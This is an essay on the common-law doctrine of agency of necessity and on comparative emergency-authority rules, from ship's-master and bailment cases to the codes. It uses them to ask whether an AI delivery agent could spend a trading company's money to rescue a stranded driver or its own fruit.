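# Agency of necessity: an agent's authority to act beyond instructions in an emergency, and whether it could govern AI agents that help strangers

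## Agents, principals and authority

Agency of necessity is a common-law doctrine that lets one person bind another to a contract, or spend or sell the other's property, without permission when an emergency demands action and there is no way to ask. The usual example is a ship's master in a distant port who sells a cargo before it rots. In the classic cases, the owner who bears the cost is also the one whose goods are saved. An AI system that buys things for a business, often when nobody is watching, might instead spend the owner's money to help somebody else. Whether the doctrine could govern that case depends first on the ordinary law of agency, to which it is an exception.

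Under § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency is the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows assent that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The Institute distils case law into numbered rules. Courts need not follow them, but DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits them with making the law of the American states more uniform. DeMott, who served as Reporter for the 2006 text, adds that agency may vary less between common-law countries than other subjects do, so English and Singaporean decisions can be read alongside American ones here with little difficulty.

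Solicitors, managing directors and many employees are agents. When an agent makes a contract within the authority the principal has given, the contract is between the principal and the third party (the seller, haulier or other person the agent dealt with), and the agent is generally not a party to it. This power carries a duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use the principal's property for the agent's own purposes or anyone else's, unless the principal consents with knowledge of the material facts.

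### Actual authority

An agent has actual authority to do an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. That belief must rest on the principal's words or conduct towards the agent, not on the agent's own conviction that the act would be good.

Some of this authority is express, meaning that the principal asked for the act in words. The rest is implied, and § 2.02 extends it to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent who must drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, because the trip requires it, but may not sell a house. In a closer case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), an attorney engaged for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement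 that formed part of a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney had no authority to do so. Authority can also come with a job, so a board that appoints a managing director impliedly authorises whatever managing directors usually do.

An agent's authority is limited by its purpose, however widely it is worded. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt, writing for all five judges in the UK Supreme Court, accepted the rule that authority to act as an agent covers only honest action in pursuit of the principal's interests. His main illustration was a case the House of Lords decided in 1929. Sir Harold Reckitt had gone abroad and left his solicitor, Lord Terrington, with a power of attorney that included signing cheques. Reckitt told his bank that this power was to apply "without restriction". Terrington used a cheque on Reckitt's account towards a Rolls-Royce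 for himself. The House of Lords held that he had no authority to do so, and approved the reasoning of a judge below, Russell J, that without a clear power an attorney cannot "make presents to himself or to others of his principal's property". The words "or to others" went further than the facts required, since Terrington had helped only himself, but they matter for an agent who is generous to others with the principal's money.

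### Apparent authority

A third party usually cannot see what passed between principal and agent, and agents would be of little use if every supplier had to telephone the principal before accepting an order. Common-law courts therefore recognise apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition in § 2.03, an agent can bind the principal where the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If a company appoints a managing director but privately forbids her to sign leases, it may still be bound by a lease she signs, because the landlord could reasonably infer from her appointment that she had authority to sign.

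The appearance of authority must come from the principal, so an agent cannot create it just by claiming to have authority. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* explains that otherwise anyone with some connection to a company could run up debts in its name. An impressive title is not always enough either. In *Skandinaviska Enskilda v Asia Pacific Breweries* (2011), Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the title "finance director" carried no particular authority, and that several banks that had lent money based on that officer's dealings could not rely on his apparent authority to borrow.

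The UK Supreme Court also settled in *Philipp* that a third party cannot rely on apparent authority after failing to make the inquiries that a reasonable person would have made. The car dealers who took Terrington's cheque had this difficulty, because they accepted it without making any inquiries even though they could see that a solicitor was paying for his own car out of another man's account.

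### When an agent exceeds authority

Suppose a company lets its transport clerk order up to £5,000 of carriage a day, and she orders £8,000 worth from a haulier who does not know about the limit. If clerks in her position ordinarily place orders of that size, she had apparent authority and the company must pay the haulier in full. It may then recover from her any loss the excess caused. DeMott notes that an agent can also be liable for the cost of a lawsuit that the principal won against the third party.

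Suppose instead that the order came from a warehouse hand whom the company had never put forward as a buyer. The company owes nothing, and the haulier can claim only against the warehouse hand. Anyone who claims to act for a principal impliedly promises the other side that they have authority to do so, and if that promise is false, they are liable for breach of warranty of authority. Singapore Law Watch cites legal authority that the agent must pay damages even after acting in good faith and without negligence. A claim for breach of warranty is of little use where apparent authority exists, because a third party who can hold the principal to the contract has lost nothing.

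Principals generally have to indemnify their agents for liabilities that the agents reasonably incur when acting within their authority. An agent who acts outside that authority ordinarily has no right to indemnity, even if she has spent her own money.

The principal may still make the transaction binding by approving it afterwards, which is called ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reproduces the definition in § 4.01(1), which gives the affirmed act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority when acting. For ratification to be valid, the agent must have purported to act for the principal. The principal must ratify the whole transaction or none of it, and must decide within a reasonable time, which may be short if the goods are fruit or vegetables.

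To ratify an act, the principal must also know the material facts and approve that particular act. DeMott's *Ratification* discusses a 2008 Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*, in which an attorney settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that the state bar keeps for such victims. The other driver's insurer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking the money. The court would not find ratification without looking further at the facts, since nothing in the fund's paperwork indicated that accepting payment would ratify the settlement.

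Ratification normally binds the principal and releases the agent from liability for acting without authority. The agent may still be liable for the loss if the principal had no real choice but to ratify, for example because disowning the deal would have badly damaged its business reputation. Good intentions do not supply authority, so even an agent who exceeds it unwittingly breaches a duty to the principal. Holding such an agent liable can seem harsh, and DeMott warns against assuming that unauthorised agents are rogues, since many are simply mistaken.

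### The duty to obey

Section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within actual authority and to comply with all lawful instructions from the principal about the agent's work. The duty to comply distinguishes agents from most others who owe duties of loyalty. A principal may give new instructions partway through a task, and may end the agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaches a contract between them.

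*Philipp* shows how strict an agent's duty to follow instructions can be. In 2018 criminals posing as investigators persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000, most of their savings, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before each of the two transfers and paid after she confirmed. She later argued that the bank should have refused because it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The UK Supreme Court held that it owed her no such duty. A bank making a payment acts as its customer's agent and must promptly carry out the customer's clear and valid instructions, even if it thinks the payment unwise.

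An agent may refuse to do something unlawful, but a reasonable suspicion of unlawfulness may not be enough. In *Westpac New Zealand v MAP & Associates* (2011), which Lord Leggatt cited with approval, a bank refused to make a payment because it believed that paying would make it party to a breach of trust. New Zealand's Supreme Court held that even a reasonable belief was no defence. The bank had to show that it would have been liable, and it could not. These are banking cases, and a payment order leaves an agent very little to decide. An agent with a less specific instruction, such as "get the goods to Leeds by Friday", has more room for judgment and must exercise it with reasonable care.

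An agent must also interpret its instructions. When an instruction is plainly ambiguous and time permits, the agent may have to ask the principal what it means. Some instructions cannot sensibly apply to the situation the agent finds. In *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978), the Australian judge McGarvie J gave the example of a carrier told to leave goods on a particular loading platform who arrives to find the factory on fire. Under his test, a bank should not carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customers would not want it carried out if they knew what the bank knew. Lord Leggatt left open whether this is the right test. The test concerns the principal's own wishes and does not allow the agent to put someone else's first.

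### AI agents and a running example

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task for someone, for example by sending messages or making payments. Its instructions can come from the developer that trained the underlying model, the business that operates a service built on it, and the user who sets the task. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls all three the "principals" of its model Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, and distinguishes them from people whose interests it should weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks instructions in the order platform, developer, user, where "platform" means OpenAI and "developer" means the business building on its model. Under OpenAI's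 *Model Spec* (2025), the model should obey developers and users except in specified categories of harmful request. Using this vocabulary does not by itself make an AI system an agent in law. This report uses "principal" in its legal sense, for the person or business whose money the system spends.

In a hypothetical case, a small trading company uses an AI agent to arrange its deliveries and lets it spend up to £5,000 a day on carriage. At 3 a.m. the AI agent receives a message from a lorry driver who says he is ill and stranded in snow. He works for another firm, and the trading company has never undertaken to look after him. The ambulance is two hours away. A recovery firm can reach him in 20 minutes, but it wants £600 in advance. The AI agent tries to contact the company's manager, who does not answer.

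The £600 is well within the daily limit, but the agent's authority may not cover this use of it. The company allowed the spending for carriage, and the money would pay to rescue someone who has nothing to do with its deliveries.

In a variation of this case, the 3 a.m. message is about a load of the company's own fruit, worth £9,000, which is stuck in the same snow and will spoil unless the recovery firm reaches it. The firm again charges £600 in advance, and the manager again does not answer. If the AI agent pays, the company spends £600 and keeps its fruit, whereas if the agent pays the same amount for the driver, the benefit goes to him.

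## What agency of necessity is and what it gives the agent

At common law, a company does not have to pay someone who rescues its fruit merely because the rescue left it better off. The usual authority is *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886). A man had mortgaged his life insurance policy and later paid premiums on it. When the policy was sold, he asked to recover those premiums from the proceeds before the mortgagee took its share, and the Court of Appeal in London refused. Bowen LJ, one of the judges, said that liabilities are not to be "forced upon people behind their backs", and that spending money to preserve another person's property gives the spender no claim on the property and, "standing alone", creates no debt.

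The words "standing alone" allow for exceptions. An owner who asks for help usually has to pay for it, and Bowen LJ made an exception for ships and goods in danger at sea, whose rescuers can claim salvage, a reward out of the value of what they save. Many civil-law systems allow a general right of recovery. Even in England the exceptions have become more important than the rule, as Lord Sumption remarked in the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), known as *The Kos*.

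Agency of necessity is one of these exceptions, and it began at sea.

### The shipmaster's power over cargo

A ship's master works for the shipowner and has ordinary authority to bind the shipowner. The cargo usually belongs to other people, who have contracted with the shipowner to carry it but have not appointed the master to act for them. In the age of sail, this caused trouble when a storm drove a ship into a foreign port and the master had no money for repairs. He could borrow on a bottomry bond, a loan secured on the ship and repayable only if the ship completed the voyage. Lawyers once thought he could not pledge the cargo as well, however great the need, according to the American decision in *Insurance Co. v. Gossler*.

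In *The Gratitudine* (1801), Judge Sir William Scott of the English High Court of Admiralty held that the ship's master could pledge the cargo. A good deal of money depended on the ruling. The American judge Joseph Story noted that the ship sold in England for barely a fifth of the amount of the bond, so the lender had to rely mainly on other security.

The U.S. Supreme Court set out Scott's reasoning in *Ralli v. Troop* (1895). Ordinarily the master's only role with the cargo is to keep it safe and deliver it. In a sudden emergency that nobody has provided for, the role of agent is "forced upon him" by "the general policy of the law", because otherwise valuable goods in his hands would have no protection. Scott's other examples of this power were throwing cargo overboard to save the ship, paying a ransom, and selling perishable goods in a port of refuge.

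Even a ship's master had limited authority. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *The Julia Blake* (1883), a master whose ship had put into port in distress pledged the cargo to pay for the ship's repairs. The cargo's owner could have reclaimed it and sent it on by another vessel for far less. The court held that the master had no authority to make the pledge, because he could pledge cargo only in urgent necessity and only where doing so benefited the cargo directly or indirectly. Indirect benefit helps explain why a cargo owner could have to pay for repairs to somebody else's ship, since goods stranded in a foreign port may be worth little until a ship can take them to market.

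English judges were slow to extend the power from sea to land. In *Hawtayne v Bourne* (1841), unpaid miners had obtained orders to seize a mine's equipment, and the resident manager borrowed from a bank to pay them. The bank then sued one of the mine's shareholders. The Court of Exchequer held that the manager had no authority to borrow, whatever the emergency. Parke B knew of only two people with such a power, the ship's master and a person who steps in to accept a bill of exchange for the honour of the person who drew it. The manager was already the owners' agent and the danger to their property was real, so in 1841 an emergency did not by itself enlarge an agent's authority on land.

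Courts later spoke of necessity in cases where railway companies were left with animals or perishable goods. A deserted wife could also buy necessaries on her husband's credit, as his agent of necessity, until Parliament abolished that power in 1970.

### The four conditions

The modern statement of the doctrine comes from Slade LJ in the Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), known as *The Choko Star*, which concerned a master's power to sign a salvage contract for the cargo owners. A master or shipowner has authority as agent of necessity if, in all the circumstances:

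1. the cargo needs salvage assistance;
2. the master or shipowner cannot reasonably communicate with the cargo owners or get instructions from them;
3. the master or shipowner acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo; and
4. it is reasonable to make the particular contract.

Outside salvage, the first condition is that the agent's action was necessary. Both sides in *The Choko Star* had agreed on the list of conditions, so neither tested its wording in argument. But the list fits the nineteenth-century cases that Parker LJ reviewed in the same appeal, and Slade LJ relied on it in his reasoning.

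Judges have given different accounts of where this authority comes from. Scott attributed it to legal policy. Slade LJ said he would readily imply a term in the contract of carriage giving the master authority when all four conditions held, since the parties must have intended it. In *Ralli v. Troop* the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned both explanations and found that the master's power and duty were the same under either. The difference could still matter to a cargo owner who wants to exclude the power, because express terms override implied ones. On Slade LJ's account, the owner could therefore rule out emergency contracts in advance. It is less clear that the owner could do so if the law imposes the authority for policy reasons.

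### Three legal effects

Suppose a haulier is carrying a trading company's £9,000 load of fruit when snow stops the lorry, and nobody at the company answers the telephone. The haulier might hire a recovery firm in the company's name, and the firm would then bill the company £600. The haulier might instead pay the £600 and ask the company to reimburse it. Or the haulier might decide that no rescue will come in time and sell the fruit at the roadside for £4,000, after which the company sues for the other £5,000. Lawyers have used the phrase "agency of necessity" for all three situations, although each raises a different legal question.

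If the haulier hires the recovery firm in the company's name, the four conditions determine whether the contract binds the company as principal. Owners have most to fear from this effect, because it puts them in debt to someone they have never dealt with. The third party bears the risk that the conditions do not hold. Under *The Julia Blake*, people who lent money against cargo had to make inquiries and judge whether the owner, if present, would or should have done what the master was doing. If they sued the owner, they had to prove that the circumstances made the master's action apparently proper.

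A lender or salvor therefore has less protection than someone who deals with an agent under apparent authority, because the cargo owner has usually said and done nothing to suggest that the master may act for it. Parker LJ made this point about ships' masters in the Court of Appeal. A contract of carriage puts the shipowner in charge of the cargo but does not make the shipowner or the master the cargo owner's agent, so there is no basis for apparent authority.

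If the haulier pays the recovery firm the £600 and wants it back, the dispute is about reimbursement. It is between two parties who already had dealings over the fruit. Most of the well-known English cases on "necessity" are of this kind.

If the haulier sells the fruit and the owner complains that it misused the owner's property, the haulier may have a defence. The classic test comes from *Lawrence v. Minturn* (1854), which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Ralli v. Troop*. In *Lawrence*, a ship's master had thrown cargo overboard. Justice Curtis said that the shipowner promises to appoint a competent master, not an infallible one. The jettison was lawful if the master was competent, an emergency actually existed, and he decided with due deliberation, fair skill, no unreasonable timidity and an honest intent to do his duty. A court applying this test does not ask whether, with hindsight,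 it would have thrown the same goods overboard.

Jettison is also the one classic case in which an agent of necessity sacrifices one person's property to save other people's. Under the rule of general average, the shipowner and the other cargo owners must each contribute to the owner's loss in proportion to what they had at stake. In *Burton v English* (1883), Bowen LJ described the master as sacrificing the goods on behalf of their owner, "whose agent of necessity he is", on the implied terms that the others would indemnify that owner afterwards.

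An AI agent that pays £600 from the company's account has spent none of its own money, so the company has nothing to reimburse it for. The company may still want to know whether the payment binds it and whether it has a claim against anyone for the use of its money.

### Recovering the cost of looking after goods

In *Cargo ex Argos* (1873), shippers sent petroleum from London to Le Havre on the *Argos* late in the Franco-Prussian war. The port was full of munitions, and the authorities had forbidden anyone to land flammable cargo. The master unloaded the petroleum into lighters (flat-bottomed barges) in the outer harbour, where the shippers could apparently have collected it, but they did not come. He waited for as long as the port authorities allowed, then reloaded it and took it back to London. The shipowners sued for freight for the return voyage and won.

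The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Admiralty cases, explained the result in terms of agency. It said that an emergency gives the master both a power and a duty to act for the safety of the cargo, and that the duty carries a right to charge the owner for expenses properly incurred. It added that the master would have had no authority if he could have obtained instructions.

A year later the Court of Exchequer decided *Great Northern Railway Co v Swaffield* (1874). Swaffield sent a horse by rail to the station at Sandy, where it arrived late at night, and the railway company put it in a livery stable. He did not collect it the next morning, and refused to give instructions unless the company took responsibility for the whole cost of keeping and delivering it. After four months the company took the horse to his farm and sued him for the stable charges. The company also won.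 Kelly CB said that its only alternative had been to leave the horse at the station or on the high road, where it would have been a danger to itself and others.

Yet *Swaffield* meets hardly any of the conditions for agency of necessity. There was little emergency, since the uncollected horse was in a stable. The company knew where Swaffield was and had heard from him. It had also taken the stabling on its own account, so it was not trying to make him liable to the stable keeper. Baron Pollock reasoned instead that the company still had the horse after the carriage contract ended and had to take reasonable care of it, and that it would be "a manifest injustice" to impose that duty without a right to recover the cost.

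In law, the company is a bailee, a person who holds another's goods and owes a duty to take care of them. In *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), the House of Lords based recovery on bailment. The *Winson* ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975 while carrying wheat to India for a state corporation. Professional salvors took about 15,429 tonnes of the wheat to Manila in barges. The weather would soon have ruined it, so they stored part of it in another vessel and the rest in a warehouse. They claimed $110,982 from the cargo owner for storage between 10 February and 24 April.

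The same facts gave rise to both a contract made for the owner and a claim for expenses. Rose explains in *From Bailment to Bailment* that the salvage contract was on a standard form that made the cargo owner directly liable to the salvors. The cargo owner did not dispute that the master had been its agent of necessity when he accepted that form. The salvors made the storage contracts in their own name and were liable to the warehouse, so the only issue there was whether they could pass the cost on to the cargo owner.

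The cargo owner argued that they could not, because nothing had prevented them from communicating with it, and the Court of Appeal had accepted that argument. The owner had known throughout that its wheat was in store at Manila but had not asked for it. Lord Diplock, with whom the other Law Lords agreed, held that a bailee seeking its own expenses need not show that communication was impossible. It was enough that the owner knew the situation and gave no instructions.

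He also suggested that it would be "an aid to clarity of legal thinking" to keep the expression "agent of necessity" for cases about whether one person can create contractual rights and obligations between another person and a third party. The wider usage had helped to confuse the case before him, because it had led the judges below to apply to a simple claim for expenses a condition that belongs to making contracts in someone else's name. He added that English law recognises agency of necessity sparingly. Lord Simon agreed with the narrower meaning and thought that bailment would often settle disputes without agency.

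There is good reason to treat the two claims differently. A bailee who lets the goods spoil through lack of reasonable care must pay the owner damages. Without a right to expenses, the railway company would have had to pay whether it looked after Swaffield's horse or neglected it. The owner can stop the expense by collecting his property or saying what he wants done with it. Bowen LJ's objection to liabilities created behind people's backs therefore has little force when the owner knows what is happening and does nothing. The objection still holds against volunteers, who had no duty to act, and Lord Diplock expressly preserved the rule for them.

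*The Kos* extended the bailee's right slightly. A Brazilian oil company had chartered a very large tanker for about three years, and it missed the payment due for June 2008. The contract allowed the shipowners to withdraw the ship, and they did so on 2 June, when it was at Angra dos Reis with part of a cargo on board. The charterers spent the next day and a half trying to change the owners' minds before they arranged to take the cargo back. Unloading finished on 5 June. The ship lost 2.64 days, but would have lost only one if the charterers had acted promptly. The owners claimed for the lost time at the market rate, which Lord Mance put at $158,864 a day, compared with $45,000 under the charter. At the market rate, the delay was worth about $419,000, excluding fuel.

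The Court of Appeal held that agency of necessity could not apply because the two sides had exchanged messages throughout, and that no other rule of bailment helped the owners. The UK Supreme Court allowed the owners' appeal. A majority held that an indemnity clause in the charter covered the loss, so it did not need to decide the bailment claim. But all five judges accepted that the owners could also recover as bailees, and Lord Mance decided the case on that ground alone. The owners had this right because the cargo had come aboard under a contract that had since ended, they still had to look after it, and their only practical course was to keep it until they could unload it at the port where the ship lay.

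Lord Sumption explained that "necessity" in these cases means that the bailee cannot perform the duty of care without spending money or suffering a loss, so no storm or fire is needed. The case is weaker authority on how much a bailee can recover. The owners were claiming mostly for the lost use of their ship rather than for money they had paid out, but the charterers chose not to argue that this made a difference.

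### The doubt about coherence

If *Cargo ex Argos*, *Swaffield* and *The Winson* are explained as bailment cases, it is unclear how much of agency of necessity remains. Lord Sumption said that the master of the *Argos* had not really been the shippers' agent, because he had only carried their petroleum home in his employer's ship. He would have been their agent if he had hired a warehouse in their name. Lord Sumption also cited Goff and Jones, the leading English textbook on unjust enrichment, which doubts that there is a coherent doctrine and suggests that the cases are "now best understood in other ways".

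Much of the case law supports the textbook. The law of bailment explains why holders of goods recover their expenses, and maritime law has its own ancient rules for jettison. The master's power to sign salvage contracts might be only an implied term in the contract of carriage. A 1989 salvage treaty, which now has the force of law in the United Kingdom, also gives masters that power, whether or not they could have asked the cargo owners. Lord Sumption described the doctrine "so far as" it exists, but his description does not fit its leading case, *The Gratitudine*. He said that the bailee must have acted for the sole benefit of the cargo, whereas the loan in that case paid for repairs to the ship.

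Bailment, however, cannot explain how an owner comes to owe money to a third party. The salvors could claim storage charges because they had a duty to look after the wheat, but that duty did not give the Manila warehouse a claim against the Indian corporation. The warehouse would have a claim only if someone had authority to contract on the corporation's behalf, and in *The Choko Star* the Court of Appeal held that only a true agency of necessity could supply that authority. Even if the authority is called an implied term, a court would still have to apply the four conditions, because the term that Slade LJ was willing to imply consisted of them. It would have to decide whether there was a necessity, whether anyone could have reached the owner, and whether the master acted reasonably and for the good of the cargo.

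In each of the leading cases on cargo, the person who acted was already lawfully in charge of the property and had a duty to protect it. The *Argos* judgment treated the master's power as a counterpart of that duty, and Scott had reasoned similarly when he asked who else would look after the goods. The duty gives the cases a common justification and supports a narrow doctrine better than a broad one. It does not settle which of the three effects follows, since the conditions for making a contract in the owner's name are stricter than those for recovering expenses. Lord Diplock defined agency of necessity as a power to bind an absent owner to a third party to protect the owner's own interests. None of these decisions gives people a general authority to spend someone else's money in an emergency, even if they spend it well.

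## When an existing agent may depart from instructions

The ship's master in the cargo cases gained authority to act for the cargo owner only when an emergency arose. The trading company, by contrast, has already put its AI agent in charge of deliveries and given it a budget and instructions. If the agent hires a recovery firm at 3 a.m. to save the company's fruit, it is relying on emergency authority, which allows an existing agent to depart from instructions in an emergency. A court has more evidence here than in the master's case, because the instructions show what the company was trying to achieve, but they may also forbid the step that would save the fruit.

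In *Hawtayne v Bourne* (1841), an English court held that an emergency did not expand a mine manager's power to borrow. American courts and several national codes more readily allow an emergency to expand an agent's powers, but how far depends heavily on the agent's job.

### The job still sets the limits

In *Moon v. Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad* (1923), the Supreme Court of Iowa held that a railway's supervisor of refrigeration had no authority to promise that the railway would cover shippers' losses. A switching crew had knocked a freight car full of strawberries, and the crates slid about eight inches. The buyers, who had agreed to pay $6 a crate, refused the fruit. According to the shippers, the supervisor, Meinhardt, told them to send it to a firm in Chicago and promised that the railway would make up any shortfall. After expenses, the berries fetched $990.50 less than the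 agreed price, and the shippers sued for the difference. The court reasoned that Meinhardt supervised icing, loading and service in transit, and that settling a damages claim was "entirely foreign" to that work.

The court accepted that emergencies can widen an agent's authority. It said this authority "inheres in the original employment" and comes into use when the emergency arises. For example, it said a train conductor may replace an absent brakeman if the train cannot run safely without one. The court also distinguished a Pennsylvania case about delayed strawberries, in which a railway's freight agent had made almost the same promise as Meinhardt. That agent ran his department and had power to dispose of refused goods "to the best advantage", so a jury could find that he had authority.

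On this reasoning, an AI agent that arranges deliveries could probably hire someone to free a stuck load, but it could not settle a customer's claim for late delivery, even if the customer demanded an immediate answer. The wider authority ends with the emergency, as Putney notes in *Popular Law Library Vol3 Contracts Agency*, so the agent's ordinary limits apply again once the fruit is safe. Putney adds that an agent with general authority has a duty as well as a right to act in an emergency. An agent who had the power to save the fruit but let it rot might therefore be liable for the loss.

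### The rules compared

The American Law Institute stated the rule in one sentence in § 47 of its first Restatement of Agency (1933). The Supreme Court of Rhode Island applied it in *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria* (1934). The president of a benevolent society had sued four of its other officers in the society's name and obtained an order that stopped them from holding a meeting. They hired a lawyer, who later claimed his fee from the society and won $225. The court reasoned that the order had left the society unable to take formal action to protect itself, so the officers had implied authority to hire a lawyer for it. Because the officers were also defending themselves, it mattered that the trial judge had found the suit was really an attack on the society.

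The 2006 Restatement covers emergencies under § 2.02, its general section on implied authority. Teachers still use the older wording, and Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* states the emergency rule in nearly the same words as § 47.

Some legislatures have written their own rules. Section 2320 of the California Civil Code gives agents a "power to disobey instructions" in certain cases. Montana enacted the same rule in 1895, and the Montana Code Annotated (2013) traces it to California and to the Field Code, a nineteenth-century draft civil code for New York. India has had an emergency rule since 1872, in section 189 of the Indian Contract Act. In Germany and Switzerland, the rule is part of the law of mandate, a contract in which one person agrees to conduct another's business. Mandates under the German Civil Code are unpaid, but section 675 extends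 the rule on instructions to paid work of the same kind. The Swiss rule is article 397 of the Code of Obligations (1911).

| Rule | When it applies | Contact with the principal | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Restatement, § 47 | An unforeseen situation arises that the authorization does not provide for, unless the parties have agreed otherwise | Communication is impracticable | Whatever it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge |
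| Third Restatement, § 2.02 | At any time | No separate condition | Acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as it reasonably understands them when acting |
| California Civil Code, § 2320 (Montana's rule is almost identical) | When dealing with the subject of the agency | There is no time to communicate | Disobey instructions, if doing so is clearly in the principal's interest |
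| Indian Contract Act, s. 189 | In an emergency | Not mentioned | Whatever a person of ordinary prudence would do to protect his own affairs from loss |
| German Civil Code, § 665 | The agent may assume that the principal would approve if aware of the facts | The agent must notify the principal and wait, unless delay is dangerous | Deviate from instructions |
| Swiss Code of Obligations, art. 397 | The agent may safely assume that an informed principal would have given permission | Circumstances prevent the agent from getting permission | Deviate from instructions on how to conduct the business |

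The American and Indian rules give an agent authority or power, so an act under those rules can bind the principal to a third party. The German and Swiss provisions govern what the agent owes the principal. Under Swiss law, if the deviation was unjustified and harmed the principal, the agent counts as having performed the mandate only if it accepts liability for the damage.

Some of the rules could cover a good opportunity as well as a disaster. Suppose a haulier offers in the middle of the night to carry all of next month's loads at half price if it is paid £7,000 in advance. The offer lasts one hour, and the payment exceeds the AI agent's daily limit. Neither § 47 nor the Indian section would allow the agent to accept, because the company faces no loss. The California section might, since it requires only a clear benefit to the principal and too little time to ask. The German section might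 too, if the agent had good reason to think that the manager would approve.

The rules also require different degrees of confidence. If the recovery firm had only a one-in-ten chance of reaching the £9,000 load in time, paying £600 would save £900 of fruit on average. A prudent owner might pay, which would satisfy the Indian section. California requires the payment to be clearly in the company's interest, which would be harder to argue when the company would lose both the fruit and the £600 nine times out of ten.

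The most important difference for the ill lorry driver is that section 47 and the California and Indian provisions all require the agent to be protecting or advancing the principal's interests, while the German and Swiss rules depend on whether the principal would approve. People sometimes approve of spending that brings them nothing. If the company's manager would obviously want the AI agent to pay £600 to reach a sick man in the snow, the wording of the German section could cover the payment. The Swiss code is less likely to cover it, because article 397 concerns instructions about how to conduct the business that the principal has entrusted to the agent, and article 396 requires special authority before an agent may make gifts.

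### Interpretation or a power imposed by law

One explanation of emergency authority is that the agent is interpreting its instructions. The principal could not foresee everything when writing them, so the agent must work out what they mean in the situation that arises. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reproduces in full, fits this account. It has the agent interpret instructions as of the moment "when the agent determines how to act", so an agent instructed on Monday must take account of snow that falls on Thursday. If the agent knows what the principal meant by an instruction, it may rely on that meaning. Otherwise it must read the words reasonably in context, including its fiduciary duty to the principal, so it cannot choose a reading merely because it likes the result. UNIDROIT's model rules for international commercial contracts similarly give agents authority for acts "necessary in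 the circumstances" to achieve the purposes of their appointment.

Changed circumstances can also reduce an agent's authority. Under § 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), actual authority ends when events should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent to the action. If the company orders a delivery to Leeds on Monday and the customer there goes bankrupt on Wednesday, the agent may no longer have authority to send the lorry, even though nobody has cancelled the delivery.

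In *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*, DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal, carrying out the principal's own decisions where the principal is absent. DeMott distinguishes agents from fiduciaries who act as a principal's substitute and can decide for themselves what would be best. On that view, an agent in an emergency still has to work out what this particular principal would want, rather than what the agent thinks best.

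Another explanation is that the law imposes the power for reasons of policy, as Scott said of the shipmaster's power over cargo. An Australian textbook published by Thomson Reuters explains agency of necessity in general the same way. The California phrase "power to disobey" fits this explanation, since an agent who interprets an instruction correctly is obeying it. The Indian section compares the agent with a prudent owner and does not mention the actual principal's preferences.

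American law once had a broader power of this kind. The Second Restatement of 1958 recognised an "inherent agency power", which could make a principal liable to a third party even when the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority. DeMott explains that it began as a catch-all for cases in which courts wanted to protect third parties from harm, and objects that it could make the principal liable even to someone who had notice that the agent lacked authority. The 2006 Restatement abandoned it. Section 47 had always been narrower, because its opening words, "unless otherwise agreed", let a principal exclude emergency authority altogether.

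Most owners want what a prudent owner would want, so the two explanations usually give the same result. They give different results when a principal has unusual wishes. Suppose the manager has told the AI agent that she would rather lose a load than let software pay a firm that nobody at the company has vetted. A prudent owner might well spend £600 to save £9,000 of fruit, so the Indian section, read literally, gives the agent authority to pay. Under § 2.02 the agent has no such authority, because it knows she does not want the payment made. The German section does not permit the payment either, since the agent cannot assume that she would approve.

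The interpretive account is better for an agent that has instructions. A principal is entitled to be imprudent with its own money, and an agent's duty to obey would mean little if it applied only to sensible orders. Barclays had to make the payments Fiona Philipp instructed even if it thought them unwise. An emergency makes it harder to find out what the principal wants, but that is a poor reason to replace the principal's wishes with someone else's.

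### When the instruction is a prohibition

In many of the standard examples, the principal told the agent to do one thing and the agent did another. In *Bartlett v. Sparkman*, an 1888 Supreme Court of Missouri case, Thad Sparkman sent his brother John to fetch a Dr McCowen for his sick wife. John could not get McCowen, so he engaged Dr Bartlett. Bartlett travelled about 14 miles to the house, where Thad told him the trouble was over and they no longer needed him. Bartlett sued for his $10 fee. The trial judge instructed the jury that he could not recover, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It said the object of John's errand was to get a physician. Without McCowen, John had to choose between riding 14 miles back for instructions and finding another doctor.

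The case is weak authority for disobeying a prohibition, because an instruction to get Dr McCowen does not forbid the agent to get anyone else. If Sparkman had said "McCowen or nobody", the court could not so easily have treated the errand as a search for any available physician. A husband could have had good reason to insist on McCowen, since John testified that Bartlett had acted as if he was drunk. The court also thought that Sparkman had "virtually ratified" the choice, because Sparkman did not complain when he turned Bartlett away that he had never sent for him.

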